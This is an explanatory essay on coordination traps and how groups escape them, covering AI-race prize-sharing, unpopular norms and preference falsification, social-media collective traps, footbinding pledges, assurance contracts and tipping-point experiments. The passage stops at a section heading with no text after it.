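Even very similar people may fail to cooperate if they doubt each other. Hofstadter describes a game invented by Bob Wolf in which 20 people each have a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, they all get $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. A player should hold back if there is more than a 10% chance that all 19 others will. If they decide independently, he must be about 89% sure of each of them. But a player who wavers slightly may realise that the others are probably wavering too. This gives him a better reason to push, and he can expect them to notice that as well. Hofstadter suspects that clever people would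 talk themselves into pushing faster than others.

### A promise to share the prize

Superrationality partly inspired later theories, often grouped as logical decision theory, in which a person chooses as if deciding what conclusion everyone who follows the same reasoning will reach. Some supporters have applied these theories to companies racing to build a superintelligent AI, proposing that the winner should share its gains with any rival that slowed down and would have shared too if it had won.

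An example with invented numbers shows what the promise could achieve. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. If two companies both go slowly, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, it has a 60% chance of winning and its rival has a 10% chance, with a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If both race, each has a 20% chance of winning, and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. The expected value of racing is therefore 60 rather than 50 if the rival goes slowly, and 20 rather than 10 if the rival races, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

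Now suppose the two companies promise to split the prize if both go slowly. The prize is so large that half of it is worth 90 to each company, which each gets for certain if both go slowly. Racing against a slow rival still brings only 60. If they believe the promise, they are in an assurance game.

But once a company has won, keeping the whole prize is worth 100 to it, while giving half away is worth 90. Supporters answer that the winner's AI could work out whether the loser would have shared, so a company that secretly meant to keep everything would get nothing if it lost. That gives both companies a reason to become trustworthy before the race ends, but not a way to do it. Directors who sincerely intend to share may change their minds when they win, or may have been replaced by then. If each company expects the other to keep everything, going slowly together is worth only 50 again, and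 both do better to race.

The companies might also disagree about who should slow down. If disaster were certain when both raced, a company facing a determined rival would do better to slow down and accept its 10% chance of winning. Each might then keep racing, believing the other will give way.

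## How can an arrangement last when most of its members dislike it?

A company racing its rivals might at least win, but people also keep up customs and governments from which hardly any of them gain. They may fear what the others will do to them if they stop, or not know that the others dislike the arrangement too. In some cases, other people's participation also makes staying out even worse than joining in.

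### Punishing people who don't punish

In a 2014 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a country with two rules. Every citizen must take strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and if anyone skips the shocks, criticises the rules or fails to enforce them, all the other citizens must kill him. Each citizen takes the shocks because he expects his neighbours to kill him otherwise, and they would do it because they expect to be killed if they spare him. The rules can therefore last without a dictator, even if nobody thinks they are good.

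Alexander's country could not last without the duty to punish people who don't punish. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishing someone usually has some downside for the punisher, while the whole group shares any benefit. People can therefore free ride by obeying a rule but leaving others to enforce it, and if everyone does that, the rule collapses. Nobody in Alexander's country can free ride this way, because staying home during an execution also breaks the rules.

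In *The economics of caste and of the rat race* (1976), the economist George Akerlof used the same idea to explain how caste rules in India could survive even if they made people poorer. An employer might profit by giving a capable man a job that his caste isn't supposed to do. But the community would then treat the employer as an outcast, along with anyone who bought from him. If his customers leave to avoid this, he loses more than he gained from the worker. So he follows the rules, and so do customers who don't care which caste made the goods they buy.

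*One Kind of Power* (Basu, 1986) turned Akerlof's idea into a general model of unpopular rule. A king demands something from his subjects and counts as disloyal anyone who refuses or who deals with someone disloyal. Suppose a subject would gain 10 by refusing, lose 2 from the king's punishment, and lose 30 if everyone shunned him. The king's punishment alone would not stop him from refusing. But if he expects the others to shun him, refusing leaves him 22 worse off. Even his friends will shun him, because a friend who would lose 5 by giving up his company would lose 32 by being punished and shunned for keeping it.

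Even if the king stopped punishing anyone, a subject who refused alone would still lose 20. Basu concludes that the arrangement doesn't need a king. "Loyalty" could be any ritual that people perform because they expect others to shun them if they don't.

A powerful person can also use this kind of pressure to make a bad bargain look voluntary. Basu describes a landlord who offers a labourer a job on terrible terms. The labourer would be better off refusing it if he could still buy food from the village merchant. But the landlord is the merchant's biggest customer, and says he will stop buying from anyone who deals with a labourer who turned him down. Suppose life without the job is worth 10 to the labourer if the merchant will serve him and 4 if not. He will then accept a job worth 5, and a visitor would think he had chosen it freely.

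These arrangements depend on what each person expects the others to do. One of the king's subjects would do better to refuse if he thought there was more than about a 73% chance that nobody would shun him. Akerlof recognised that people can also leave together. Suppose the king has 100 subjects, and the harm of being an outcast falls in proportion to the number of people who still deal with you. Any 74 of them would then gain by refusing together, even if the king punished them all. Organising that many people would be hard, but ten relatives who supplied each other with nearly everything they needed could refuse on their own.

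Basu imagines a kingdom with an inner and an outer province, where people want only goods made in their own province. In one equilibrium, everyone in the outer province refuses to pay the king and everyone in the inner province pays. People in the two provinces may feel the same about the king, although travellers would probably call the outer subjects brave and the inner ones toadies. The outer subjects can safely refuse because everyone they trade with also refuses.

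A king who understood this would also treat any attempt to organise as disloyalty, much as Alexander's country punishes criticism. Someone has to speak first, but Basu thinks nobody will if each person believes the others probably won't join.

The model leaves out much about caste, including that upper castes gained from the rules and that many people believed in them. *Caste in Stone* (Hoff and Pandey, 2026) applies the economics of identity instead. A man who thinks a certain job is not for people like him may avoid it even if nobody would punish him for taking it.

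### A hundred prisoners with dials

The folk theorem in game theory describes how bad such arrangements can get. It got its name because it was common knowledge among game theorists in the 1950s, long before anyone published a proof. It applies when the same players repeat a game indefinitely and care about the future almost as much as the present. Almost any average result that is possible in the game can then be an equilibrium, as long as each player does better than he could guarantee himself if all the others tried to hurt him as much as they could.

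The theorem applies to the quiet trenches, where each side held its fire because the other would shoot back. It also applies to some horrible cases. Jessica Taylor, who has worked on AI safety theory, invented one in the dialogue *Hell is game theory folk theorems* (2023).

A hundred prisoners each have a dial that they can set anywhere from 30 to 100. The prison's temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of their settings. The heat hurts the prisoners but can't kill them, and they all want it as low as possible. If they played only one round, each would choose 30, because a lower setting makes the prison cooler whatever the others do.

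Now suppose everyone follows a different rule. They all set 99. If anyone chooses a lower number than the rule requires, they all set 100 in the next round and then go back to 99.

A prisoner who sets 30 while the others set 99 lowers the temperature to 98.31, a relief of 0.69 degrees. In the next round everyone sets 100 as punishment, which makes it one degree hotter than if he had set 99. If he keeps his dial at 30 while the others set 100, the temperature is 99.3 in every later round, which is still worse than 99. As long as there is always more than a 70% chance of another round, he does best to set 99 like everyone else.

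He also has a reason to join in punishing others. If he chose 30 in a punishment round, that round would be 0.7 degrees cooler, but he would trigger another round at 100, which would be one degree hotter than it would otherwise have been.

Many readers objected that no sane prisoner would punish someone for cooling the room. *Explaining "Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems"*, a post that sets out the example more plainly, replies that a Nash equilibrium requires only that nobody gains by changing alone. The definition doesn't cover how people would come to follow such a rule, or what would happen if two of them broke it together. If two prisoners kept their dials at 30, the temperature would be 98.6 even if the other 98 set theirs to 100 forever. The two would be better off than before, and nobody could punish them any further.

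One stubborn prisoner might also be enough, according to *Milder temperature makes a hell stable*. If he sets 30 in every round whatever happens, the others end up setting 100 in every round. They can't punish anyone further, so each can turn down his own dial without making his future any worse. Once they realise this, they all turn their dials down.

The stubborn prisoner loses 0.3 degrees a round if nobody ever follows him, and gains 69 degrees a round if everybody does. So if he is patient, it is worth trying as long as he sees more than about a 1 in 230 chance that everybody will follow.

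The same post shows that a less terrible arrangement would be harder to break. A ruler who has already made life almost as bad as possible has little left to threaten people with. Suppose instead that the prisoners normally set 90, and that each person who disobeys adds one degree to everyone's setting in the next round, up to 100. Ten rebels would then push the punishment to its limit, and 15 would have to hold out together before they were better off than they had been at 90.

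It is also hard to see how a group would get into the 99-degree arrangement. One reader of the explanatory post wrote a simulation in which players occasionally switched strategies, usually to one that had been doing well. In all ten runs, every player ended up at 30 degrees. But the players started with random strategies, so the simulation is better evidence that a group is unlikely to enter the arrangement than that it could easily leave. Another reader suggested that such a rule might begin when it was useful, perhaps in a freezing prison, and persist after that because nobody dared to discuss it.

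Real people do sometimes punish each other for failing to waste money. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, put Australian students in groups of four. In each of 20 rounds, every student received 30 units of money and could put up to 20 of them into a common pot. For each unit in the pot, each of the four students received 0.2 units. Someone who contributed a unit therefore lost 0.8 and gave the other three only 0.6 between them.

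The students contributed an average of 0.7 units a round when they could not punish each other, and 3.4 when they could pay one unit to take three from someone else. Those who gave more than the rest of their group did most of the punishing, and those who gave less received most of it. The extra contributions cost each student an average of 10.8 units over the whole experiment, or about 43 Australian cents, not counting what they spent on punishment.

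That isn't a large loss, and it isn't clear that the students disliked the arrangement. Abbink and colleagues asked another group how appropriate each contribution was, and rewarded those who picked the most common answer. More than half of the group rated giving nothing "very inappropriate". Many people seem to have punished stinginess out of habit, although in this game giving nothing was best for everyone. *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* (Kamijo, Kira and Nitta, 2020) found that wasteful contributions also increased when players could reward each other.

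### What people keep to themselves

Taylor's prisoners all know that everyone wants a cooler room. Outside such examples, people often hide what they want, so someone who hates a custom may believe that most of his neighbours like it.

*The Power of the Powerless* (Havel, 1979) describes a greengrocer in communist Czechoslovakia who puts a sign saying "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. He doesn't care about the slogan, and his customers don't read it. He would be ashamed to put up a sign that said "I am afraid and therefore unquestioningly obedient," although that would be true. The official slogan lets him obey without admitting why. But thousands of these signs hang in shops and on lampposts, and together they remind people what everyone else is doing and what they had better do themselves.

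If the greengrocer stops putting up the sign and starts saying what he thinks, he will lose his job as manager and go to work in the warehouse for less pay. His children may not get into university. Havel thinks that most of the people who punish him will have no more conviction than he had, and will do it partly so that nobody suspects them. Basu saw this as a real case of his kingdom without a king, though he did not try to check whether Havel's description of Czechoslovakia was accurate.

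Unlike the prisoners' choices, the greengrocer's sign misleads his neighbours about how many people support the government. When he takes it down, they learn that he was only pretending, and they may wonder who else is. Havel thought the system could survive only if everyone pretended, so it could not tolerate even one greengrocer who stopped.

The economist Timur Kuran calls the greengrocer's behaviour preference falsification, which means giving in to social pressure to publicly support what one privately opposes. In 1991 he used the idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe had surprised almost everyone. In his theory each person has a threshold for joining the opposition, as Granovetter's rioters had for joining the riot. The threshold falls as the person's dislike of the government grows.

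Kuran imagines a population of ten people. One always protests and one never does. Each of the other eight joins once the opposition reaches a certain share of the population, and their thresholds are 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80%. At first only one person protests, so the opposition stays at 10%. Then one of the two people with a threshold of 20% has a bad experience with an official, and his threshold falls to 10%. He joins, which leads the others to join in turn, until nine of the ten are protesting. If the person with a threshold of 60% had had the bad experience instead, the opposition would have stayed at 10%. Because people lie to informers, even the government's informers would have had trouble telling these two cases apart beforehand.

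In Leipzig, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government on 9 October 1989, and roughly 300,000 did so two weeks later. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. In a survey Kuran cites, taken afterwards, only 5% of East Germans said they had expected a peaceful revolution a year before it happened, and 76% said it had completely surprised them. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Kuran says that people dislike falsifying their preferences and suffer for it. That may be one reason why they stopped so quickly when stopping began to look safe.

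This account is difficult to test with evidence from after a revolution, because people then have good reason to say they always opposed the old government. Protest had also become less dangerous in 1989, since the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had shown that he would not send troops to save his allies. Some people would have protested for that reason alone, even if they had known their neighbours' opinions for years.

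In "The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms" (2009), Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy compared what people do in public with what they do in private. They asked people to rate wines, or in a second experiment an academic text, after showing them misleading ratings that supposedly came from the rest of their group. Many went along with the group. Participants then evaluated the other members, one of whom had disagreed with the majority. Those who had gone along with the group criticised the dissenter when the others would see their evaluations, but not when the evaluations were private.

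A third experiment suggests why. Observers who saw someone criticise a dissenter were more likely to think the critic sincerely agreed with the majority. Someone who only pretends to support a custom can therefore pretend more convincingly by attacking people who break it. Enforcement may start this way without a rule like the one in Alexander's country, since people may punish dissenters to protect their own reputations even if nobody has threatened them. Each person who does so makes the custom look more popular than it is. The stakes in these experiments were very low, though, and people may be slower to hurt someone over a real custom than to rate a stranger poorly for his taste in wine.

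If people keep up a custom mainly because they overestimate its support, telling them the truth should weaken it. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott tested this in Saudi Arabia for "Misperceived Social Norms" (2020). They gathered 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups drawn from the same neighbourhoods, and asked them privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. Eighty-seven percent said yes, but about three quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their group had said yes.

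The experimenters then told half of the men, chosen at random, the true figure for their group. Afterwards, each man chose between a gift card and free registration for his wife with a job-matching service. Of the men who had heard the true figure, 32% chose the job service, compared with 23% of those who had not.

Three to five months later, the experimenters telephoned the men to ask what their wives had done.

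| Wives who had, outside the home | Husband not told | Husband told |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a job | 6% | 16% |
| Had an interview | 1% | 6% |
| Found work | 7% | 9% |

The difference in the last row is small enough to be due to chance. The other two differences are hard to explain except by what the men learned about each other, because the experimenters did not change the law, the jobs available or anyone's own opinion of working women. But two thirds of the men who heard the true figure still took the gift card, so other things must have mattered more to most couples. The method also works only on customs that really are unpopular. If a survey had found that 87% of the men opposed women working, publishing it would probably have made life harder for the few who didn't.

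### When staying out gets worse

People sometimes take part in an arrangement they dislike even when they know that others dislike it too and that nobody would punish them for leaving. Imagine a student who would be happiest if a certain app did not exist. If none of her classmates use it, staying off it is worth 0 to her. As more of them join, she misses jokes, plans and news, and once they all have, staying off is worth −40. Using the app along with everyone else is worth −10. She would have to be paid at least 30 to give it up alone, but she would pay up to 10 to get rid of it for everybody.

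An economist who looked only at the first of these numbers would conclude that the app benefits her. People usually measure the value of a free product this way, by asking users how much they would need to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps using it.

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) looked for people like her among more than 1,000 American college students. (Leonardo Bursztyn had also worked on the Saudi study.) The researchers asked students who used TikTok or Instagram to put a price on deactivating their accounts for four weeks in three situations. The table gives the averages for users reported in *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026).

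| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users wanted if other students were also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone taking part, including themselves, to quit | $24 | $6 |

On the last question, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform. Non-users disliked the platforms more, with 83% willing to pay to have TikTok switched off on their campus and 56% willing to pay to have Instagram switched off. Including non-users raises the average amount people would pay to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram. This is an externality, since users make life worse for people who have stayed away.

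Students might name any figure if nothing depended on it, so the experimenters attached real money to the answers. They told the students they would later draw a dollar amount at random and offer it to people for deactivating, but only to those whose answers implied they would accept. A student who needs at least $50 then does best to say so. If she asks for $80, she may miss a $60 offer she would have accepted, and if she asks for $30, she may end up quitting for $40, which is less than she needs.

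It was harder to give the question about the whole campus real consequences. In an earlier version of the study, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) explain that they truthfully told students the mass deactivation would go ahead if two thirds of the students at their university signed up. On average, students in the Instagram survey put the chance of this at about 45%. Their doubts don't seem to explain the result, because students who thought the deactivation more likely put an even lower value on the platform. The students also knew that some people on campus would not take part, so they may have been willing to pay more for a campus with no users at all.

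The experimenters also ran the study with map apps. People don't feel left out when their friends use a map, and students put a clearly positive value on the existence of these apps. Only 5% said they would prefer a world without them. If some students simply resented technology companies or the time their friends spend looking at phones, or if the unusual way of asking lowered answers for any product, the value put on maps should have been low as well.

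Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who wanted their platform gone why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the most common answer, given as the main reason by 40% of the TikTok users and 76% of the Instagram users. Others mentioned entertainment, information or addiction. Someone addicted to an app might want to escape it even if nobody else used it, so some of the dislike may not come from other people's choices.

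The same may be true of goods that people buy for status. In a separate survey, 44% of people who had bought luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex said they would rather live in a world without any such brands, as did 69% of people who owned none. Respondents had no money at stake, and it is easy to claim not to care about luxury goods.

The social media results have limits too. College students live close together and organise much of their social life online, so they probably suffer more from staying out than older people would. And when the experimenters asked TikTok users whether they would prefer a world without it, only 33% said yes, far fewer than the 60% who had put a negative value on it. Instagram showed the opposite pattern, with 57% preferring a world without it and 46% putting a negative value on it. So neither platform had most of its users against it on both measures. The measures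 may differ because four weeks without an app on one campus is not the same as abolishing it. A student might pay for her campus to go without TikTok for the month before her exams and still want it back afterwards.

The second row of the table also gives some evidence on whether students could leave by agreement. When they imagined that the others were being asked to quit too, they still wanted nearly $40 to quit themselves, and about 70% still put a positive value on having access. They therefore seem more like the shopkeepers in the first town, who would reopen as soon as the others had closed, than like those in the second. If so, a joint promise to quit would not last without a rule to keep people off, such as the bans that some governments have introduced for children. The comparison isn't exact, because the students were probably picturing a campus where many people were still online.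 Instagram might lose most of its appeal once all of a student's friends had gone, but TikTok might lose less, because it mostly shows people videos by strangers.

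## How have groups managed to leave a harmful competition together?

Students who wish an app did not exist need some way of leaving it together. Bans often fail to achieve this. China's Manchu rulers banned footbinding in 1665 and threatened offenders with severe penalties, but families continued the practice. Two centuries later, it disappeared from much of the country within a generation. One explanation is that parents had found a way to stop at the same time.

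### A promise with two halves

In footbinding, a mother usually bent her daughter's four smaller toes under the foot when the girl was about six and bandaged it tightly, day and night, to produce a pointed foot about four inches long. This was very painful and crippled women, and perhaps one girl in ten died of it. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, argues that parents who opposed the custom kept it up because they thought an unbound daughter would not find a good husband. Small feet gave a girl an advantage over rivals with larger ones, but once everyone bound their daughters' feet, girls suffered the pain without gaining the advantage.

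In 1874 missionaries founded a society for converts who wanted to stop footbinding. They borrowed the signed pledge from American campaigners against alcohol. Members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Chinese reformers took up the idea, and a society based in Shanghai eventually had 300,000 members.

The promise about sons made the promise about daughters much safer. If 30 families had agreed only to leave their daughters' feet unbound, nobody would have been committed to marrying those girls. Because the same families also promised that their sons would marry women with unbound feet, the girls had potential husbands within the group. Each family that joined gave the existing members more choice of spouses for their children.

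Mackie uses Schelling's diagrams to distinguish two thresholds, much like those of the shopkeepers in the second town. At the lower one, families in the society become better off than when everyone bound their daughters' feet, and at the higher one, even an outsider does better to stop. He says that the temptation to break the promise disappears at the lower threshold, but his diagram implies that it lasts until the higher one. Between the two, a member could still gain by binding a daughter's feet and marrying her to one of the many families outside. Early members therefore needed another reason to keep the promise, and Mackie notes that they belonged to the same churches and that breaking a public promise damaged a family's honour. The societies also told people that no other country bound women's feet, which lowered both thresholds by making the custom look worse.

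In Tinghsien, a conservative rural district south of Beijing, the proportion with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to zero in 1919. (These must be figures for girls growing up at the time, since older women still had bound feet.) Mackie thinks gradual modernisation can't explain such a sudden collapse.

Later researchers have questioned whether marriage had much to do with footbinding. Brown, Bossen and colleagues (2012), in *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China*, used interviews with 7,314 rural women. Ninety-nine percent of the women had married, though only two thirds of those who married by 1949 had ever had their feet bound. In most regions, a bound girl was no more likely than an unbound one to marry into a richer household. In Sichuan, bound women were slightly more likely to do so (34%, against 30% of the others).

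This damages Mackie's theory less than it first seems to. The theory depends on what parents expected, and more than a third of the women connected footbinding with marriage. Many of the women also married when the custom was already dying, so unbound brides were common. But the belief outlived the custom, which is harder to square with his theory. If parents stopped binding because they had come to expect that unbound daughters would find husbands, fewer women should have kept believing that binding led to a better marriage.

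The main rival explanation is economic. Bossen and Gates (2017), in *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, argue that binding made young girls sit still and work with their hands, and that families gave it up when industry changed the work available to women. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018), in *Economic correlates of footbinding*, used surveys of 7,683 women and found that those who had done handwork for sale or wages as girls were more likely to have had their feet bound. Having heard of a government ban made no detectable difference to whether they were bound. But the study didn't test the effect of pledges, and the women came from inland, mostly rural areas, where footbinding lasted decades longer than in the coastal cities.

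Evidence from Taiwan gives some support to both sides. The share of women on the island with bound feet fell from about 68% in 1905 to 11% in 1920. In *Sweet Unbinding*, Cheng, Fan and Wu (2021) found that many more women unbound their feet in townships where sugarcane spread, because cane growers needed women in the fields. Yet among the Hoklo, the island's largest ethnic group, binding was rarer where more Hakka people lived nearby, and Hakka men did not look for brides with bound feet. Campaigns had also persuaded many parents to spare their young daughters before the sugar boom began. The explanations fit together fairly well. When a bound daughter's work is worth less, her parents lose less by stopping, so fewer other families have to join them before stopping is worthwhile.

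Mackie predicted that pledges would also help end female genital cutting in Africa. He later described learning in 1998 that villages in Senegal had invented the same technique without having heard of his article. Development agencies have since spent millions of dollars on programmes that end in public declarations.

Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, tested the theory behind these programmes in 45 communities in Sudan. If families cut their daughters mainly to match their neighbours, almost everyone in a community should do it or almost no one should. In that part of Sudan, families put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut, so the researchers photographed the toenails of girls starting school, and doctors asked the girls whether they had been "purified." Among about 2,300 girls, cutting rates varied smoothly across communities, and only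 one community reached 100%. Families who cut their daughters lived next door to families who didn't. Some people in every community said they would refuse a marriage over cutting, so a pledge might help them, but it is unlikely to make families abandon the practice rapidly where neighbours already differ.

### Signing only if others sign

Mackie's first members took a risk because they could not know how many families would follow. The American campaign Wait Until 8th removes most of this risk for parents who want to delay giving their children smartphones. Parents promise to wait until the end of eighth grade, when a child is about 14, but the promise takes effect only when ten families in the same school and grade have made it. The campaign keeps their names secret until then, so no parent has to stand out alone. It now has more than 145,000 pledges. The small threshold makes sense because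 a child who fears being left out cares mainly about classmates.

Britain's Parent Pact had signatures from over 165,000 parents at more than 15,600 schools by early 2026, according to *Smartphones and Children's Mental Health* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Fiscal Studies. That averages fewer than eleven parents per school, spread over several year groups, so many of them must still have few fellow signatories in their child's year. The paper also found that recorded social, emotional and mental health needs fell in English schools where at least a fifth of families had signed, compared with similar schools where very few had. This is encouraging, but parents who can organise a fifth of a school may be changing other things too.

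An assurance contract is a pledge that binds people only if enough others make it too. It protects them from acting alone, but each person may still think signing is pointless. In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, Tabarrok (1998) proposed addressing this by having the organiser promise to pay everyone who signed if the pledge fails to reach its threshold.

Tabarrok's example is a dike, shown here with simpler numbers. Suppose ten households would each gain 100 from a dike that costs 600. A builder offers to build it for 65 from each household if all ten sign. Going to the town hall to sign is a nuisance equivalent to losing 1. In the second version of the contract, the builder also pays each signatory 5 if the plan fails.

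| One household's gain | The other nine sign | At least one of them doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't sign | 0 | 0 |
| It signs the ordinary contract | 34 | −1 |
| It signs the contract with a bonus | 34 | 4 |

Under the ordinary contract, a household that is sure someone else will stay at home should stay at home too. If every household thinks this, the dike doesn't get built. With the bonus, signing pays better whatever the others do. So all ten sign, nobody receives the bonus, and the builder makes a profit of 50.

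This works because all ten must sign, but that also lets one household that doesn't want a dike stop the project and leave the builder owing 45 to the other nine. If the builder instead asks for only eight signatures, at 80 each, a household that expects eight others to sign gets 100 by not signing and only 19 by signing, so free riding returns. If everyone predicts the others correctly, exactly eight sign and two get a free dike, but the households have to work out which two. Tabarrok notes that this problem disappears if the builder can keep non-signers from using what they didn't pay for, as with a toll bridge.

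Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested refund bonuses on students at Purdue University. Groups of ten had two minutes to pledge 300 units towards a project that was worth about 600 to them in total. They succeeded 43.5% of the time with ordinary refunds, 60.5% when failure brought a bonus of 20% on top of the refund, and 67% when only pledges in the first minute earned the bonus. The difference between the two kinds of bonus could be due to chance. A newer experiment, described in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), involved owners who could each hold out for a better deal while others sold. In the later rounds, the owners reached the required number of sales nearly twice as often when there was a bonus. Even under the best scheme, a third of the Purdue projects failed, although all of them were worth more than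 they cost.

These contracts also need someone to enforce them. In the first of the two shopkeepers' towns, where a shop gains by reopening once its rivals have closed, all 100 shopkeepers would sign an assurance contract, but they would still need a court to keep their shops closed.

### Australia's age limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required social media companies to take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. Companies can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but children and parents face no penalty. A rule for everyone ought to suit parents who would keep their children off social media if other parents did, much as the helmet rule suited hockey players who didn't want to look frightened.

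eSafety (2026), the country's online safety regulator, reported that companies removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of that December. This overstates how many children left, since one child can have several accounts and can open new ones. A better measure comes from a two-year study of more than 4,000 children and families. According to eSafety, the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% before the rule to 42.1% about three months after it began. So roughly one account holder in five had gone, and a child who left would probably still have found most of his friends online.

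The companies' methods help to explain this. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* describes platforms that invited children to take an age test even though they had already given an age under 16, and others that let children repeat the test until they passed. Some did too little to stop children from opening new accounts. A company has little reason to be strict if its competitors are not, because the children it turns away may go to them. The rule therefore has to solve a collective action problem among companies before it can solve the one among children. The regulator has begun investigating possible breaches.

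It is too early to judge the effects on children's lives. The first results, in eSafety's *Early days Early Insights* (2026), cover only three months. If the benefit depends on most of a child's friends leaving, a fall of ten percentage points may not help much.

Regulators could also make it easier for people to leave a platform on their own. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a platform can gain users by making life worse for people who stay away. TikTok, for example, shows comments only to people with accounts, and X does the same with full threads. Limiting such features would help non-users without forcing anyone off the platform. The researchers also suggest that groups could agree to spend certain hours offline together. Some of the researchers have a financial interest in this idea because they have founded a company, Nomo, to arrange it.

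### The law schools and the ranking

In some competitions a few members have much less to lose than the rest. American law schools had complained for decades that the U.S. News & World Report ranking rewarded them for spending money on applicants with high test scores and punished them for helping graduates into poorly paid public service. But applicants used the ranking, and a school that refused to take part risked a lower rank. When Reed College stopped sending data for the magazine's separate college ranking in 1995, U.S. News promptly dropped it to the bottom tier.

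On 16 November 2022, Yale Law School announced that it would no longer cooperate with the U.S. News ranking. Yale had come first every year since the ranking began, so leaving was unlikely to hurt its reputation. Harvard withdrew the same day, and within a few months more than 40 of nearly 200 law schools had followed. This order is what we would expect from Granovetter's model, since the most famous schools had the lowest thresholds and made it safer for others to leave.

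The ranking continued anyway. The American Bar Association requires law schools to publish figures on admissions, jobs and bar exam results, and U.S. News used these to rank every school, whether or not it cooperated. In the next edition Yale tied for first with Stanford. The schools did win some changes. The magazine stopped counting spending per student, gave less weight to schools' reputations among academics and lawyers, and gave full credit for graduates in school-funded fellowships. But jobs and bar exam results now made up more than half of the score, so schools had a new set of numbers to compete over.

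The boycott failed to end the competition because U.S. News could rank the schools without the data they withheld. Applicants and employers, whose attention kept the ranking going, had not joined the boycott. A similar boycott that medical schools began in January 2023 had more effect because there was less public data about them. In 2024 U.S. News replaced the medical schools' numbered ranks with broad tiers and left many of the boycotters unranked.

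### Stopping before the race begins

Leaving a competition is easier before anyone has invested much in it. In December 2024, 38 scientists published "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" in Science, asking their colleagues not to create mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life uses only one. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice it, and the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. The scientists feared that it could spread through people, animals and plants.

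They thought that making a mirror cell was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try to make one and that funders refuse to pay for such work, but they supported continuing research on separate mirror molecules, which might make long-lasting drugs. Some of them, including the biologist Kate Adamala, had wanted to make mirror cells, and Adamala gave up her project. Researchers met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss how to carry out the recommendations, and UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a moratorium on creating mirror cells.

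A laboratory whose staff believe the warning about mirror bacteria has no reason to race to create one, because it would threaten them as much as everyone else. So most scientists needed only information to hold back. This differs from both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, since a scientist who accepts the danger should hold back even if others go ahead. But agreement among nearly all scientists isn't enough, because one person can ruin the result for everyone, as in Hofstadter's lottery. That person might doubt the danger or want to cause harm.

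The agreement is also weaker where researchers have more to gain. Scientists disagree about whether to make a mirror ribosome, a version of the machinery that cells use to build proteins. It would make mirror drugs much easier to produce, but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. A researcher who stops working on it gives up something valuable, and a rival may publish first.

### How many people have to move first?

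Experimenters can start a group in a bad equilibrium and see what gets it out. In "A Change Would Do You Good" (2006), the economists Jordi Brandts and David Cooper put people in groups of four and had each choose to work 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. Each person lost 5 points for every hour they worked and gained 6 for every hour worked by whoever in the group worked least. If all four worked 40 hours, each gained 40 points compared with doing nothing. But someone who went from 0 to 10 hours lost 50 points unless the other three also worked at least 10, so the move was worth trying only if they thought the chance of that was above five in six. In most groups, hours fell towards zero.

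After ten rounds the experimenters raised the payment from 6 points to 8, 10 or 14. Many groups then escaped from low effort, and the large increases worked no better in the end than the small ones. Even at 8 points, a person still needed to be 62.5% sure that the others would raise their effort too, so the higher payment alone doesn't explain the change. The increase seems to have served mainly as a signal to everyone at once that it was time to try again. When the experimenters later cut the payment, most groups that had reached high effort stayed there.

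This is more hopeful than the experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, in which groups of 14 to 16 collapsed as soon as effort became costly again. Group size probably explains much of the difference. In a second study, "It's What You Say, Not What You Pay" (2007), Brandts and Cooper found that messages from a manager did more to help a group recover than higher payments did.

A group may also change because some of its members refuse to go along with the rest. Damon Centola and colleagues tested this in "Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention" (2018), with 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, pairs of players proposed names for a face in a photograph and earned money if the names matched. Each group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then added people instructed to propose the same alternative name every time. The old name survived in groups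 where these people made up less than about 25% of the total, but most of the others switched in groups where they made up 25% or more.

The 25% threshold comes from a game in which nobody cared which name won, and different payoffs would move it, though people often quote it as a law of society. In "Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments" (2021), James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler studied players who gradually came to prefer a new choice but paid a penalty for differing from the people they met. A model based on thresholds correctly predicted in 96% of cases whether a group would change. Many groups stayed with the old choice long after it had become bad for them, even when the players themselves had set the penalty. Helping players see that everyone would gain from the change led most groups to make it.

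### Keeping the agreement

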